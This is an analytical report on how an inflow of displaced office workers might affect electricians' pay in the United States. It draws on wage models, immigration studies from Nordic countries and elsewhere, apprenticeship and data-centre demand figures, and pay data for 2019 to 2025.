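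For electricians, the expert tasks include finding faults, reading blueprints and applying the electrical code. If a headset could recognise a circuit, point to the fault and show the wearer which wire to connect where, a helper with a few months' training might do much of what now takes years to learn. In the formula, s would then rise sharply even if no office workers started apprenticeships. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets was once "a real differentiator", though any driver can now follow directions from a phone.

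AI could also raise electricians' pay by reducing the time they spend on administration. A self-employed electrician may spend hours on quotes, invoices, ordering parts and arranging appointments. If software did all that, the electrician would spend more of the working day on skilled work.

Licensing would prevent the headset from bringing a large number of new electricians into the trade. As long as states require thousands of supervised hours, a helper with perfect instructions still can't legally do a journey-level electrician's job alone. States have a better reason to keep this requirement than to make taxi drivers memorize streets, because bad wiring can start a fire. They would still face pressure to relax it if contractors could show that guided helpers made no more mistakes than licensed electricians.

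Even if the rules don't change, a good AI tutor might help apprentices learn faster. Autor and Thompson mention research in which AI tools helped junior customer service agents master their jobs sooner. If the same happened in electrical work and states shortened the required training, career changers would have less to lose by trying, and existing electricians would face competition sooner.

### Models in which electricians could gain

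Other models predict much better outcomes for people whose work AI can't do. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, those who build AI, and everyone else, such as doctors and teachers. In its model, as AI improves, pay falls for the replaceable workers and rises in line with GDP for the last group. Pay rises faster than GDP for the builders because the AI industry has to outbid other employers for them.

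The builders in the paper are engineers, software architects and researchers. It doesn't mention electricians, who would ordinarily belong in the paper's third group of workers. But electricians who can wire data centres could reasonably be counted as builders, because they also have customers elsewhere. On that reading, the paper's formal model supports Krishan Guha's expectation of large wage gains for such workers.

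The model does not show that those gains would survive an inflow, because it fixes the number of workers in each group. The third group splits a constant share of GDP, so each person's pay falls if the group grows faster than GDP. Builders' pay also falls when replaceable workers retrain as builders. This retraining makes AI cheaper to produce, which lowers the pay of the workers still competing with it. While AI is taking over their work, the pay gap between them and the builders stays the same. Jackson and Kanik still think retraining is worthwhile, because more people end up on the higher wage.

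Supply therefore has the same effect in this optimistic model as in the pessimistic ones. Its predictions differ because it includes a large rise in demand, and because its displaced workers find other work at lower pay without waiting in a queue.

Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes research that compared patents since 1850 with the tasks people did in each decade. For most of that time, new technology mainly hurt manual occupations, but the researchers' model predicts that AI will reduce demand for office workers relative to manual workers over the next five to ten years.

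Manual work can grow relative to office work without adding any jobs. Suppose an economy has 60 office jobs and 40 manual ones, and 20 of the office jobs disappear. Manual work's share of all jobs rises from 40 to 50 percent, but there are still only 40 manual jobs. Kellogg Insight also cautions that the number of blue-collar jobs won't necessarily rise. If it doesn't, there is no extra demand to absorb the 20 people looking for work.

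Böhm and colleagues do predict growth for one manual occupation, building construction, which is separate from electrical work. They used experts' 2022 assessments of which tasks technology could replace to project the effects on the German labour market. In their projection, relative pay in building construction rises, and the occupation's share of employment grows by more than a quarter over ten years. The two largest sources of new workers are machine operation and warehousing. If American construction follows the same path, office workers will compete for places with factory and warehouse workers who are already used to physical jobs.

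### When the customers lose their jobs

The demand term can also be negative, since laid-off office workers put off work on their homes. Suppose households pay for 40 percent of electricians' work and cut their spending on it by 10 percent. Demand for electricians then falls by 4 percent. If there is also an inflow of 4 percent and both elasticities are 1, pay drops by 4 percent, twice the drop from the inflow alone. The inflow and the fall in demand are likely to coincide because the same layoffs would cause both.

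Demand from data-centre construction could outweigh the effect of new entrants on electricians' pay nationally, but many electricians could still be worse off. An electrician who works on houses in a city with many unemployed software developers gets little benefit from a building site three states away, unless they are willing to travel.

Demand may also fall before the retrained workers retire. Data centres need far fewer electricians once they open, so demand depends on companies continuing to build new ones. Someone who starts training at 40 and qualifies at 45 will want work for another 20 years. If the building boom ends before then, d will fall back while the number of electricians stays high.

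## Past inflows of workers and what happened to pay

Most of the elasticities in the previous section's models came from other occupations and countries. Past inflows show more directly what happened to pay when many people entered an occupation. Most of the well-studied inflows are waves of immigration. Immigrants differ from displaced office workers in several ways, but borders can open suddenly, which makes the effect on pay easier to measure than when people enter a trade gradually over decades.

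### Painters and electricians in Norway

Immigrants tend to go where there is plenty of work, so pay is often already rising in the places and trades they choose. A simple comparison can therefore make it seem that immigration does no harm to pay, or even raises it. Bratsberg and Raaum (2012), in *Immigration and Wages*, avoided this problem by using a natural experiment in Norwegian construction.

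Electricians in Norway need a certificate from a national safety directorate, and most foreigners have to pass tests to get one. Painters and carpenters do not need a certificate, so immigrants, mainly from Sweden, Poland and the Baltic states, went mostly into those unlicensed trades. From 1998 to 2005, immigrants' share of the workforce rose by half in painting firms and doubled in carpentry firms, but it hardly changed in electrical and plumbing firms. All these trades depend on the same building cycle, so electricians' and plumbers' pay is a reasonable guide to how painters' and carpenters' pay would have grown without the immigrants.

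The study used payroll records for about 217,000 native-born people who worked full time in construction during those eight years. It divided the industry into 16 branches and tracked how each person's daily pay changed with the immigrant share in their branch.

Bratsberg and Raaum estimate that a 10 percent increase in the number of immigrants lowers natives' pay by 0.6 percent. Immigrants made up 8.5 percent of the workforce on average, so in a branch with 1,000 workers, 10 percent more immigrants means eight or nine extra people, or 0.85 percent more workers. The estimate therefore implies that 1 percent more workers lowers natives' pay by about 0.7 percent.

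The two elasticities in the wage formula would have to add up to about 1.4 to produce that result. The German model implied a much weaker effect, between 0.24 and 0.42 percent. The Norwegian figure may be somewhat too high, because the payroll records omit people working off the books, temporary agency staff and workers sent by foreign contractors. If there were 50 percent more immigrants than the records show, the effect would be about 0.5 percent.

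Employers didn't have to cut anybody's pay for painters' pay to fall behind electricians' pay. Painters who stayed in the industry still got average raises of 2.7 percent a year, before inflation, but their pay grew more slowly than electricians' pay did.

### How departing workers hid the effect

Comparing average pay across the 16 branches without accounting for who left shows almost no effect of immigration. Low-paid natives were leaving the branches where immigration was rising, which raised average pay in those branches.

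Average pay in a trade can rise even as the workers who stay earn less, if low-paid workers leave. Suppose three painters earn $20, $25 and $30 an hour, an average of $25. Competition lowers everyone's pay by $1, and the lowest-paid painter quits. The other two now earn $24 and $29, so the average rises to $26.50. Among Norwegian painters, average pay grew by 3.7 percent a year with the leavers included and 2.7 percent without them. Bratsberg and Raaum found the full effect of immigration only when they followed the same individuals over time. For the same reason, a surplus of electricians might not show up in their average pay.

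By 2005, 27 percent of the natives who had worked in construction before 2001 had left the industry. About half of them had found other jobs, but more than a third were receiving welfare benefits, such as disability or unemployment payments. People from branches with more immigrants were more likely to end up on benefits or without registered income from work, but no more likely to have found a job elsewhere. Bratsberg and Raaum don't claim that immigration caused these exits. If it did, it harmed some of the workers who left as well as lowering the pay of those who stayed.

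Some unrelated reason, such as new technology, is unlikely to explain why electricians' pay was growing faster. The study also looked at people with the same trade diplomas who worked outside construction, for example in utilities or public administration, and their pay didn't follow the same pattern.

Customers may have benefited. Bratsberg and Raaum estimate that 10 percent more immigrants in a branch reduced its prices by 1.1 percent. However, Statistics Norway constructs these price indices largely from labour and material costs, so lower wages would lower the index even if builders kept all the savings as profit. This evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence on pay.

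This is the closest case to a large inflow of electricians, but electricians were the protected group. The estimate shows how painters and carpenters did compared with them, so it does not directly measure what would happen if thousands of people qualified as electricians.

### After the European Union expanded

A much larger inflow began in 2004, when ten countries, including Poland, joined the European Union and their citizens gained easier access to Norwegian jobs. In *Labour Immigration and Union Strength*, Finseraas, Røed and Schøne (2018) compared native men whose trade qualifications usually led to licensed work with those whose qualifications usually did not, before and after 2004.

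Among men who stayed in the same job, hourly pay in the exposed group fell about 2 percent behind pay in the protected group. The gap averaged 0.9 percent from 2004 to 2008 and 4.6 percent from 2009 to 2013. Norway had meanwhile extended agreed minimum pay and conditions to foreign construction workers, which should have limited undercutting.

Finseraas and colleagues also followed everyone who was in the industry in 2003, including those who later left. By 2013, the exposed workers had fallen roughly 9 percent behind the protected workers in earnings and had worked about four months less over the decade.

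Finseraas and colleagues estimate that pay fell by 0.78 percent for each percentage point rise in immigrants' share of the workforce, close to the 0.79 percent implied by Bratsberg and Raaum's earlier results. Both studies rely on the same licensing rules and cover some of the same years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Similarly, in Finland, *Labor Market Effects of Open Borders* (Kuosmanen and Meriläinen, 2025) found that after the 2004 EU enlargement, the more exposed construction workers earned about 9 percent less a year than the less exposed ones. The gap was still there ten years later.

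An earlier version of the study, in Kuosmanen's *Essays on Economics of Immigration and Education* (2020), explains why it compared painters, plumbers, carpenters and builders with electricians, both in the Helsinki area and elsewhere in Finland. Most of the newcomers stayed around Helsinki, where the ferries from Estonia arrive, and few worked as electricians. Workers under 30 and over 50 lost the most. Many of the younger ones changed employers or industries, and older ones became more likely to retire.

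The Finnish effect was small relative to the number of newcomers, however. Kuosmanen roughly estimates that at least as many foreign workers arrived as there were natives in the exposed trades around Helsinki. If so, each 1 percent increase in workers lowered earnings by less than 0.1 percent. The Norwegian estimate implies that doubling the workforce would lower earnings by nearly 40 percent, and the fall in Finland was far smaller. The number of newcomers to Finland is uncertain, because many remained employees of foreign firms and didn't have to register. Even so, the Finnish result is a good reason not to apply the Norwegian estimate to a very large inflow.

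Finnish electricians seem to have gained when cheaper painters and builders arrived, probably because more construction meant more wiring. Some of the 9 percent gap may therefore be a gain for electricians rather than a loss for everyone else, and the same could be true in Norway. Office workers who took up other building trades could also raise electricians' pay, for the same reason.

### When employers hire fewer people instead

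An inflow of workers can make jobs much harder to get while lowering pay only slightly. In 1991, Germany began letting Czechs work in districts near the border but required them to keep living in the Czech Republic. *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment* (Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler, 2017) estimates that an inflow of Czech commuters equal to 1 percent of local employment reduced natives' pay by 0.13 percent and their employment by 0.93 percent.

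In a district with 10,000 workers, 100 commuters would therefore have left about 93 fewer natives in work, while somebody earning $30 an hour would have lost 4 cents an hour. Native employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer natives, and few existing workers lost their jobs. Pay fell more for younger workers, while employment fell more for older workers. The policy lasted only about two years, so these are short-run effects, and pay might have fallen further if the commuters had kept coming.

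An inflow of workers can also reduce the number of training places. *Train or Hire?* (Røed, Schøne and Strøm, 2023), a draft paper on Norwegian construction, covers firms with at least five employees between 1999 and 2017. When the immigrant share in a branch rose by 10 percentage points, firms had about 25 percent fewer apprentices on average. Training a beginner takes time and money, and firms had less reason to do it when they could hire somebody already trained.

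The same result could also have occurred if young people had lost interest in the exposed trades and fewer had applied. Røed and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of students starting construction courses in each county, and the estimate hardly changed. The decline was gradual, perhaps because firms let their existing apprentices finish first.

Former office workers would at first need these training places. Once they qualified, contractors would have more trained electricians to choose from and might take on fewer beginners. That would protect electricians' pay by slowing the inflow, but leave fewer opportunities for the next group of school-leavers.

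### Israel and Miami

After the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on emigration, immigrants increased Israel's population by 12 percent between 1990 and 1994. *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (Friedberg, 2001) found that natives' pay grew more slowly in the occupations that took the most immigrants. But many immigrants couldn't find work in their old professions and took whatever jobs were available, often in occupations where pay was already growing slowly.

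Friedberg dealt with this by using immigrants' jobs in the Soviet Union to predict which occupations they would enter in Israel, since those earlier jobs couldn't have depended on recent changes in Israeli pay. On this measure, the inflow had no detectable harmful effect, but the estimates were imprecise because a former occupation is only a rough guide to the job someone ends up in. Simple comparisons therefore hid a fall in pay in Norway and apparently exaggerated one in Israel.

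Researchers disagree much more about Miami. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans sailed from the port of Mariel to the United States, and those who settled in Miami increased its labour force by about 7 percent. *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card, 1990) compared Miami with similar cities and found virtually no effect on the pay or unemployment of less skilled workers.

Borjas (2017), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, looked only at non-Hispanic men without a high school diploma, the group most likely to compete with the newly arrived Cubans. These men's pay dropped by 10 to 30 percent. The Cubans increased the number of workers without a diploma by nearly 20 percent, so each 1 percent increase in those workers would have lowered pay by about 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

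The main weakness of Borjas's result is its small sample, roughly 20 men in the survey each year. Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, also showed that the survey began to include more Black men in this group at about the same time. Black men earned less on average, so the group's average pay could have fallen without any individual's pay changing. That makes the largest estimates hard to believe. Still, Borjas was right to look at the workers most directly in competition, because an average for all of Miami could easily hide a loss in one group, just as a national average would hide a loss among electricians.

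### The range across studies

*Does Immigration Affect Native Wages?* (Nedoncelle, Marchal and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,992 estimates from 88 studies published between 1985 and 2023. On average, when immigrants' share of the workforce rose by one percentage point, natives' pay fell by 0.27 percent. The estimates ranged from a fall of 3.6 percent to a rise of 3.1 percent. A 1 percent increase in the number of immigrants lowered natives' pay by an average of 0.03 percent, about half the Norwegian effect.

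Chance accounts for little of this spread. An important reason is that the studies measure different things. Some compare workers grouped by skill, which shows how the most exposed group does relative to the others. Others compare whole regions, so they also capture the gains from new customers and from the extra work that newcomers create for people with different skills. Nedoncelle and colleagues found that the regional studies tended to produce smaller and more positive estimates.

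For electricians' pay, the effect of an inflow on the workers who compete directly with the newcomers matters more than its effect on average pay. Pay in the building trades also seems to be more sensitive than average to inflows of workers. *The Short-Run Impacts of Immigration on Native Workers* (Mérel and Rutledge, 2017) found that a rising immigrant share in construction in US cities reduced the annual earnings of US-born construction workers.

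The table converts the main results to a common measure. The conversions are rough, because some studies measure hourly or daily pay and others annual earnings.

| Inflow | Approximate size | Fall in pay from 1 percent more workers |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian construction, 1998–2005 (Bratsberg and Raaum) | Immigrant share up from 8 to 11 percent after 1999 | 0.7%, or 0.5% if the records missed a third of immigrants |
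| Finnish construction after 2004 (Kuosmanen) | 100 percent or more of natives in exposed trades | Less than 0.1% |
| Czech commuters in Germany (Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler) | Varied by district | 0.13% |
| Soviet immigrants in Israel (Friedberg) | 12 percent of the population | None detected |
| Cubans in Miami (Card) | 7 percent of the labour force | None detected |
| Cubans in Miami (Borjas) | Nearly 20 percent of workers without a diploma | 0.5% to 1.5% |
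| Average of many studies (Nedoncelle and colleagues) | Varied | About 0.2% |

The results for Norway deserve the most weight because they come from the relevant industry and a large set of individual records, and the study could account for the people who left. But the other results make it hard to assume that the 0.7 percent figure would apply to every trade or to inflows of every size.

### When the newcomers already live in the country

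Displaced office workers would be changing occupations within one country. Such moves are harder to study because people usually change occupations for reasons that also affect pay.

Beaudry, Green and Sand argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that US demand for highly skilled office work began to fall around 2000, while the number of graduates kept growing. Graduates moved into jobs that less educated people had usually done. Those people moved into even less skilled jobs, and some stopped working.

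This is the best-known historical example of the chain reaction that Citrini Research imagines for the late 2020s. The evidence comes from national trends, so other causes, such as trade and the 2008 recession, are harder to rule out than in the Norwegian study. It also doesn't include an estimate of how far pay falls when a given number of graduates enter an occupation.

If many office workers lost their jobs at once, manual workers in unlicensed jobs would face competition first, such as delivery drivers, painters and perhaps electricians' helpers. Electricians would probably be affected later and less directly, because graduates can't enter a licensed trade straight away.

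An influx of workers doesn't always lower pay. As computers took over routine clerical and factory work, some people moved into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) reports that the share of US working hours in service jobs grew by 30 percent between 1980 and 2005, partly because of this shift, and that pay in those jobs rose. Demand for the services must have grown enough to absorb the new workers, and Krishan Guha expects the same for work that AI can't do.

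Mass layoffs in Germany reduced demand for workers at other firms. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2020) found that regions with a mass layoff went on to lose many more jobs than the original employer had cut, especially at firms in the same broad industry. Workers under 50 avoided lasting job losses largely by moving away, which would help less if AI caused layoffs across the country.

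### What a licence does to pay

Licensing can raise pay by keeping people out of an occupation, but licensed workers may also earn more because they are better trained. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that licensed US workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without a licence. If electricians earned the same premium and licensing caused all of it, licensing would account for about $9,600 of their $63,190 median pay. The true amount is probably lower, because surveys can't capture every difference between licensed and unlicensed workers.

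*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) uses the fact that some states license occupations that others don't. Licensing raised pay and reduced the number of people working in an occupation, but the extra pay covered only about 60 percent of what the required training cost workers. High pay in a licensed trade therefore partly compensates workers for the years they spent qualifying, and newcomers have to make the same investment to receive it.

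If states responded to mass layoffs by shortening the training, some of the extra pay would probably disappear. Finland relaxed a different kind of barrier when it let employers in certain occupations and regions hire workers from outside the EU without first showing that no local worker was available. According to *Regulating Labor Immigration*, more non-EU workers then entered those occupations, and most of the increase came from people already living in Finland. Changing the rules for an occupation can therefore bring in workers who already live in the country.

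### How office workers differ from immigrants

Immigrants who settle in a country rent homes, buy food and hire tradespeople, which adds to the demand for other people's work. Displaced office workers were already spending money in the country, and they will probably spend less after losing their salaries. Displaced office workers moving into a trade should therefore lower its pay more than the same number of settled immigrants with the same skills would.

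This difference is a serious problem for comparisons with Israel and Miami, but a smaller one for the other cases. The Czech commuters went home after work and presumably spent most of their money there. In the Norwegian records, about half of the immigrants weren't registered as residents, and Bratsberg and Raaum think this group probably added less to local demand than other immigrants would have.

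Language and background also affect how directly workers compete. In *Immigration Wage Impacts by Origin*, Bratsberg, Raaum and colleagues (2010) found that immigration lowered natives' pay in Norway overall. Their 2014 published version found that pay responded more to immigrants from other Nordic countries than to those from developing countries, probably because Nordic workers could more easily do the same jobs. Former American office workers speak the same language as other American electricians and, once qualified, would hold the same licence, so contractors would have little reason to treat them differently.

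However, many of the Polish and Swedish builders already knew their trade when they arrived, so they could compete for experienced workers' jobs in their first week. A former call-centre agent starts with no relevant skills and would need years to reach that point. The effect on experienced electricians' pay should therefore appear more slowly than it did in Norway. It could also be smaller, because customers and young people choosing a career would have time to adjust.

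Office workers may also be less willing than temporary migrants to work for low pay. Kuosmanen notes that temporary migrants may accept wages that permanent ones would refuse, for example because they plan to spend the money in a cheaper country. A former software developer with an American mortgage can't do that. But someone who has been unemployed for a year and then spent four years on an apprenticeship might accept a low offer rather than waste the training.

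Norway's licence requirement kept foreign electricians out because the authorities didn't usually accept their qualifications, but it didn't stop Norwegians who were already qualified. In a boom, the trade could draw on people who had trained years earlier and left. In 2005, 23 percent of the qualified electricians working for electrical firms had recently worked outside construction, compared with 16 percent of carpenters in carpentry firms.

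American office workers have no electrical qualification to bring back into use, but neither their nationality nor their previous career prevents them from earning one. Having to get a US licence will therefore delay them but not keep them out permanently.

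## Whether office workers are moving into the trades now, and what pay is doing

Researchers could measure the effects of past inflows of workers only after the newcomers had arrived. If American office workers are becoming electricians now, enrollment in apprenticeships and training courses should rise first, and any effect on electricians' pay should appear much later.

### Counting the people who move

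The most direct count of office workers becoming electricians would come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. It covers the same addresses again a year later, so researchers can match people's answers and see who has changed occupation. But electricians hold only about one in 200 US jobs, so a sample of roughly 50,000 workers would include about 240 of them. If 1 percent of those had moved from office work in the past year, that would be two or three people, too few to distinguish from chance.

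Researchers have produced "scant information" on how many people are retraining because of AI, according to Yoder (2026) in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, an article for the education news site The Hechinger Report. The available figures are mostly about young people. The number of people aged 24 or under in registered apprenticeships rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but few of them had an established career to lose. That figure also covers every occupation and ends before the layoffs of 2025 and 2026.

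Enrolment in trade-focused two-year college programmes has grown by almost 20 percent since 2020, according to Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025). Measuring from 2020 makes the growth look larger, because the pandemic kept many students away from two-year colleges that year.

Some electrical apprenticeships have grown much faster. In South Bend, Indiana, the union programme grew from about 140 apprentices to 460 in a few years, its training director told the America's Work Force Union Podcast. IBEW Local 1105, east of Columbus, Ohio, has about 900 apprentices, according to Columbus Building Trades' *Dorsey Hager talks data center education, apprenticeship surge and Southern Ohio opportunities*. Both programmes expanded because contractors had data centres to build. Neither figure shows how many apprentices used to work in offices.

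An estimated 27,000 to 36,000 people start electrical apprenticeships each year. If one in ten of them came from an office job, that would be about 3,000 people a year, or less than half a percent of the trade's workforce. The net gain would be smaller if some of them took places that other applicants would have filled.

Many people who worry about AI are also seeking jobs outside the trades. Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains career changers to teach, had 30 percent more applications in 2026 than in 2025. Its chief executive, Heath Morrison, told Yoder that many newcomers had feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. This is a company's account of its own applicants, but it at least concerns people who already had careers.

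### Surveys and individual stories

Surveys of people's career plans give much larger numbers. KQED's *Gen Z Embraces Trades as the College-to-Career Pipeline Cracks* cites a survey by Resume Builder, a company that helps people apply for jobs, in which more than a third of Gen Z graduates were working in skilled manual jobs or planned to. That figure includes people who are only thinking about moving, and the jobs range from welding to veterinary care. By contrast, only 0.6 percent of the construction apprentices who started between 2013 and 2023 had a bachelor's degree. That share may well have risen since, but it would have to rise enormously to match the survey.

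Other polls measure worry about AI. In a Pew Research Center poll released in August 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Scripps News' *Gen Z trades tech for tools* reports that 65 percent of Gen Z workers think a degree won't protect them from losing a job to AI. People who believe this may still not change occupations, just as the Belgian jobseekers did not when researchers told them about shortage occupations.

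Reporters have easily found graduates in electrical apprenticeships. In her November report on the Electrical Trades Center in Columbus, *She went to college to become a social worker* (2026), Andrea Hsu of NPR found that apprenticeships were drawing people of all backgrounds, including graduates. Marketplace interviewed Hancock, an apprentice in Washington State who had been to university and "not gotten a career out of it". In Detroit, Julian Johnson left environmental testing for a five-year electrical apprenticeship, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Trade Up* (2025).

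These stories show that educated people can get into the trade and are willing to try it, but they don't help much in estimating how many 40-year-old programmers or call-centre agents have been laid off and started again as electricians. Hancock never had an office career, and environmental testing and social work are very different from coding and call-centre work. Erika Miguel, whom Scripps News interviewed, left a technology job, but she did so because she was tired of feeling like "a cog in the wheel", and she trained in upholstery.

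Training providers have a reason to tell such stories. Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026) relies heavily on Jason Altmire, who runs an association of career colleges. His example is a Philadelphia high school where all 24 graduates of a welding course found jobs paying at least $50,000. That is a good result for 18-year-olds, but results from 24 of them don't show how career changers fare.

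### A boom in data centres and a slump elsewhere

Demand for electricians is very strong near data centres. Members of IBEW Local 26, the union branch around Washington, D.C., do close to half of their work on data centres, according to Hsu's *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (September 2026). In central Ohio, data centres account for about 40 percent of the hours that union members in all the building trades work, the union official Dorsey Hager said in Columbus Building Trades' *Dorsey Hager talks record apprenticeship outreach, data center momentum* (May 2026). South Bend didn't have enough local electricians for a single large data centre, so others travelled in.

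Estimates of the national shortage of electricians vary widely, and the people who publish them usually benefit if more workers train. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the aim of the IBEW, an electricians' union, to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade. It also lists technology companies that pay for training, including Google, which announced a $10 million grant for electricians in April 2025. More electricians would give the union more members and let the companies build faster.

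Mike Rowe's foundation says the country needs 500,000 more electricians, according to Moneywise. Adding that many would make the trade about 60 percent larger, while official projections are for 9 percent growth over ten years. The foundation also said that applications for its scholarships had grown tenfold since 2024. Training scholarships are popular, but the number of applicants doesn't measure the shortage of electricians.

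Other figures suggest that demand for manual workers is falling. Entrepreneur's *Blue-Collar Careers Were Supposed to Be AI-Proof*, which summarises New York Times reporting from spring 2026, says that job openings for blue-collar workers such as plumbers, electricians and factory workers have dropped 40 percent since 2022, and that hiring in manufacturing and construction is as low as in the 2009 recession. The headline applies the 40 percent to hiring, but the article applies it to openings. These openings are vacancies at a given time, so they aren't comparable with the 72,700 openings a year in the official projections.

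Both accounts can be true. Suppose that in 2022 employers had 100 vacancies for manual workers, 10 at data centres and 90 elsewhere. If data-centre vacancies triple to 30 and vacancies elsewhere fall from 90 to 30, the total drops by 40 percent. A contractor in northern Virginia can then be desperately short of workers in the same year that a house-builder in another state stops hiring.

The reported causes fit this explanation. Entrepreneur says high interest rates have frozen the housing market and taken steady work away from tradespeople, and that tariffs have raised manufacturers' costs. Interest rates and tariffs matter much less to a technology company rushing to open a data centre. Midstory, an Ohio news site, reports that in December 2025 non-residential builders employed more people than residential builders for the first time since 2020.

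Factories also account for much of the fall. In 2025, the newsletter Apricitas Economics calculated that the country had lost 65,000 industrial jobs over the previous year, after gaining 250,000 in 2024. Construction had slowed, but the vast majority of the losses were in manufacturing and transport. The 40 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of demand for electricians, though it is relevant to anyone who takes "learn a trade" as advice to do manual work in general.

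A shortage of experienced electricians also doesn't guarantee openings for beginners. *The Real AI Talent War Is for Plumbers and Electricians* reports that, in plumbing, companies building data centres are reluctant to use apprentices because small mistakes can delay a whole project. It suggests that trainees may need more rigorous preparation first. Some apprentices do get this work. Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice with Local 26, is wiring a site in an area known as Data Center Alley, but he is nearly qualified and so less of a risk than someone who left a call centre six months ago.

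### What happens when the building stops

Local 26 depends heavily on data-centre work. If that work halved and everything else stayed the same, members would lose nearly a quarter of their hours. That is close to the share of the IBEW's construction members who were out of work in the 2008 recession.

A fall of that size could come from politics as well as from the technology companies' finances. Hsu cites Gallup polling in which seven in ten Americans didn't want AI data centres in their area. The union's political coordinator, Don Slaiman, now spends many hours at council meetings arguing for new projects. Chris Brooks, who first worked on a data-centre site in 1999, told Hsu that nothing lasts forever and that he keeps hearing about moratoriums. But the union has more work coming, including a $100 billion AI project in southern Virginia.

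Travelling electricians can leave a town like South Bend when a project ends, which limits the harm to the local job market. That won't help much if many data centres finish at about the same time.

The apprentices who joined during the boom will still be qualifying. Local 1105 recently graduated just over 70 electricians, its largest class ever, and Hager expects every later class to exceed 100. Assuming its 900 apprentices are spread evenly over five years, about 180 would qualify each year if nobody dropped out, or 120 if a third did. Local contractors need them today but may not in 2030. Some are probably former office workers, but any local surplus would be just as large if they had all come straight from school.

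### How an electrician could earn $300,000

Carrie Charles, whose staffing firm benefits when more people want the jobs it fills, cites a salary of $300,000, and press stories also mention $240,000. Figures like these draw people to the trade, and some people can earn this much, mainly through overtime.

Herrera earns $43 an hour and had just moved to 60-hour weeks when Hsu met him, with time-and-a-half and double pay for the extra hours. The table shows what 60-hour weeks would pay annually at his rate, at Local 26's journey-level rate and at the national median, assuming 50 weeks a year and time-and-a-half for all hours over 40 a week.

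| Hourly rate | Annual pay, 40-hour weeks | Annual pay, 60-hour weeks | Weekly hours needed for $240,000 | Weekly hours needed for $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30.38 (national median) | $60,800 | $106,300 | 119 | 145 |
| $43.00 (Herrera) | $86,000 | $150,500 | 88 | 106 |
| $59.50 (journey level, Local 26) | $119,000 | $208,300 | 67 | 81 |

An electrician earning the national median wage would have to work 17 hours a day, seven days a week, to make $240,000. A fully qualified electrician at Local 26 could make that much working 67 hours a week, or fewer hours if some of the overtime paid double. But those hours would have to be available all year, and few people could sustain them for a whole career.

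Location matters nearly as much. Oregon had the highest average pay of any state in May 2025, at $99,750, according to EC&M, an electrical trade magazine. Electricians can travel to a better-paid area, but then they have to live away from home or move. If the contractor gives them an allowance for food and lodging, the advertised pay package may include that money, even though it goes toward expenses such as a motel.

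Some impressive figures are business revenue, not pay. Moneywise mentions former scholarship recipients whose businesses generate $3 million a year, but the owners have to cover wages, materials, vehicles and insurance before taking anything home.

The official threshold for the top tenth of electricians, $108,510, isn't strictly comparable with any of this, because the survey behind it leaves out overtime pay and the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Many electricians therefore earn more than the official numbers suggest. Even so, $300,000 for an ordinary 2,080-hour year would be $144 an hour, nearly five times the median rate.

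### Electricians' pay since 2019

Electricians' pay rose much more slowly than other people's between May 2019 and May 2025, according to the official survey of employers. It should have risen faster if the whole country were desperately short of electricians. Athens Tech's *Electrical Construction Systems Technology*, a college page that reprints the official figures, gives a median of $56,180 for May 2019. By May 2025 the median was $63,190, an increase of 12.5 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 25.5 percent over the same six years, so electricians' median pay bought roughly 10 percent less in 2025 than in 2019.

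The table converts each year's figures to May 2025 prices using the government's main consumer price index. The 2020 and 2023 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* survey, and the 2024 figures come from *Electricians salary*, a website that republishes the survey.

| May of | Median pay | Median in 2025 prices | Top tenth earned more than | Top tenth in 2025 prices |
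|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $56,180 | $70,500 | $96,580 | $121,200 |
| 2020 | $56,900 | $71,300 | $98,720 | $123,800 |
| 2023 | $61,590 | $65,100 | $104,180 | $110,100 |
| 2024 | $62,350 | $63,800 | $106,030 | $108,500 |
| 2025 | $63,190 | $63,200 | $108,510 | $108,500 |

Pay rose faster for workers in general. The median for all occupations was $19.14 an hour in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and $24.51 in May 2025, a rise of 28 percent, slightly more than inflation. The typical electrician earned 41 percent more than the typical worker in 2019, but only 24 percent more in 2025. If electricians had kept their 41 percent lead, their median pay would now be about $71,900 a year.

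Electricians' pay was still falling behind other workers' pay in the latest year, when the data-centre boom was well under way. Their median pay rose by 1.3 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, compared with 3.0 percent for all workers. Amtec's *The State of U.S. Construction Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026) found that the median for construction and extraction workers as a whole rose by 2.0 percent, with the gains concentrated in management and some non-electrical trades. Amtec is a staffing firm, so it had little to gain from reporting that electricians' pay was lagging.

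The official pay figures probably miss part of the boom because the survey excludes overtime and the cost of benefits. Contractors who can't find enough electricians may offer longer hours instead of a higher rate, especially where a union contract fixes the rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also changed its estimation method between 2019 and 2025, so small differences over that period may not mean much. A 10 percent fall is still hard to dismiss, and the survey also excluded overtime in 2019.

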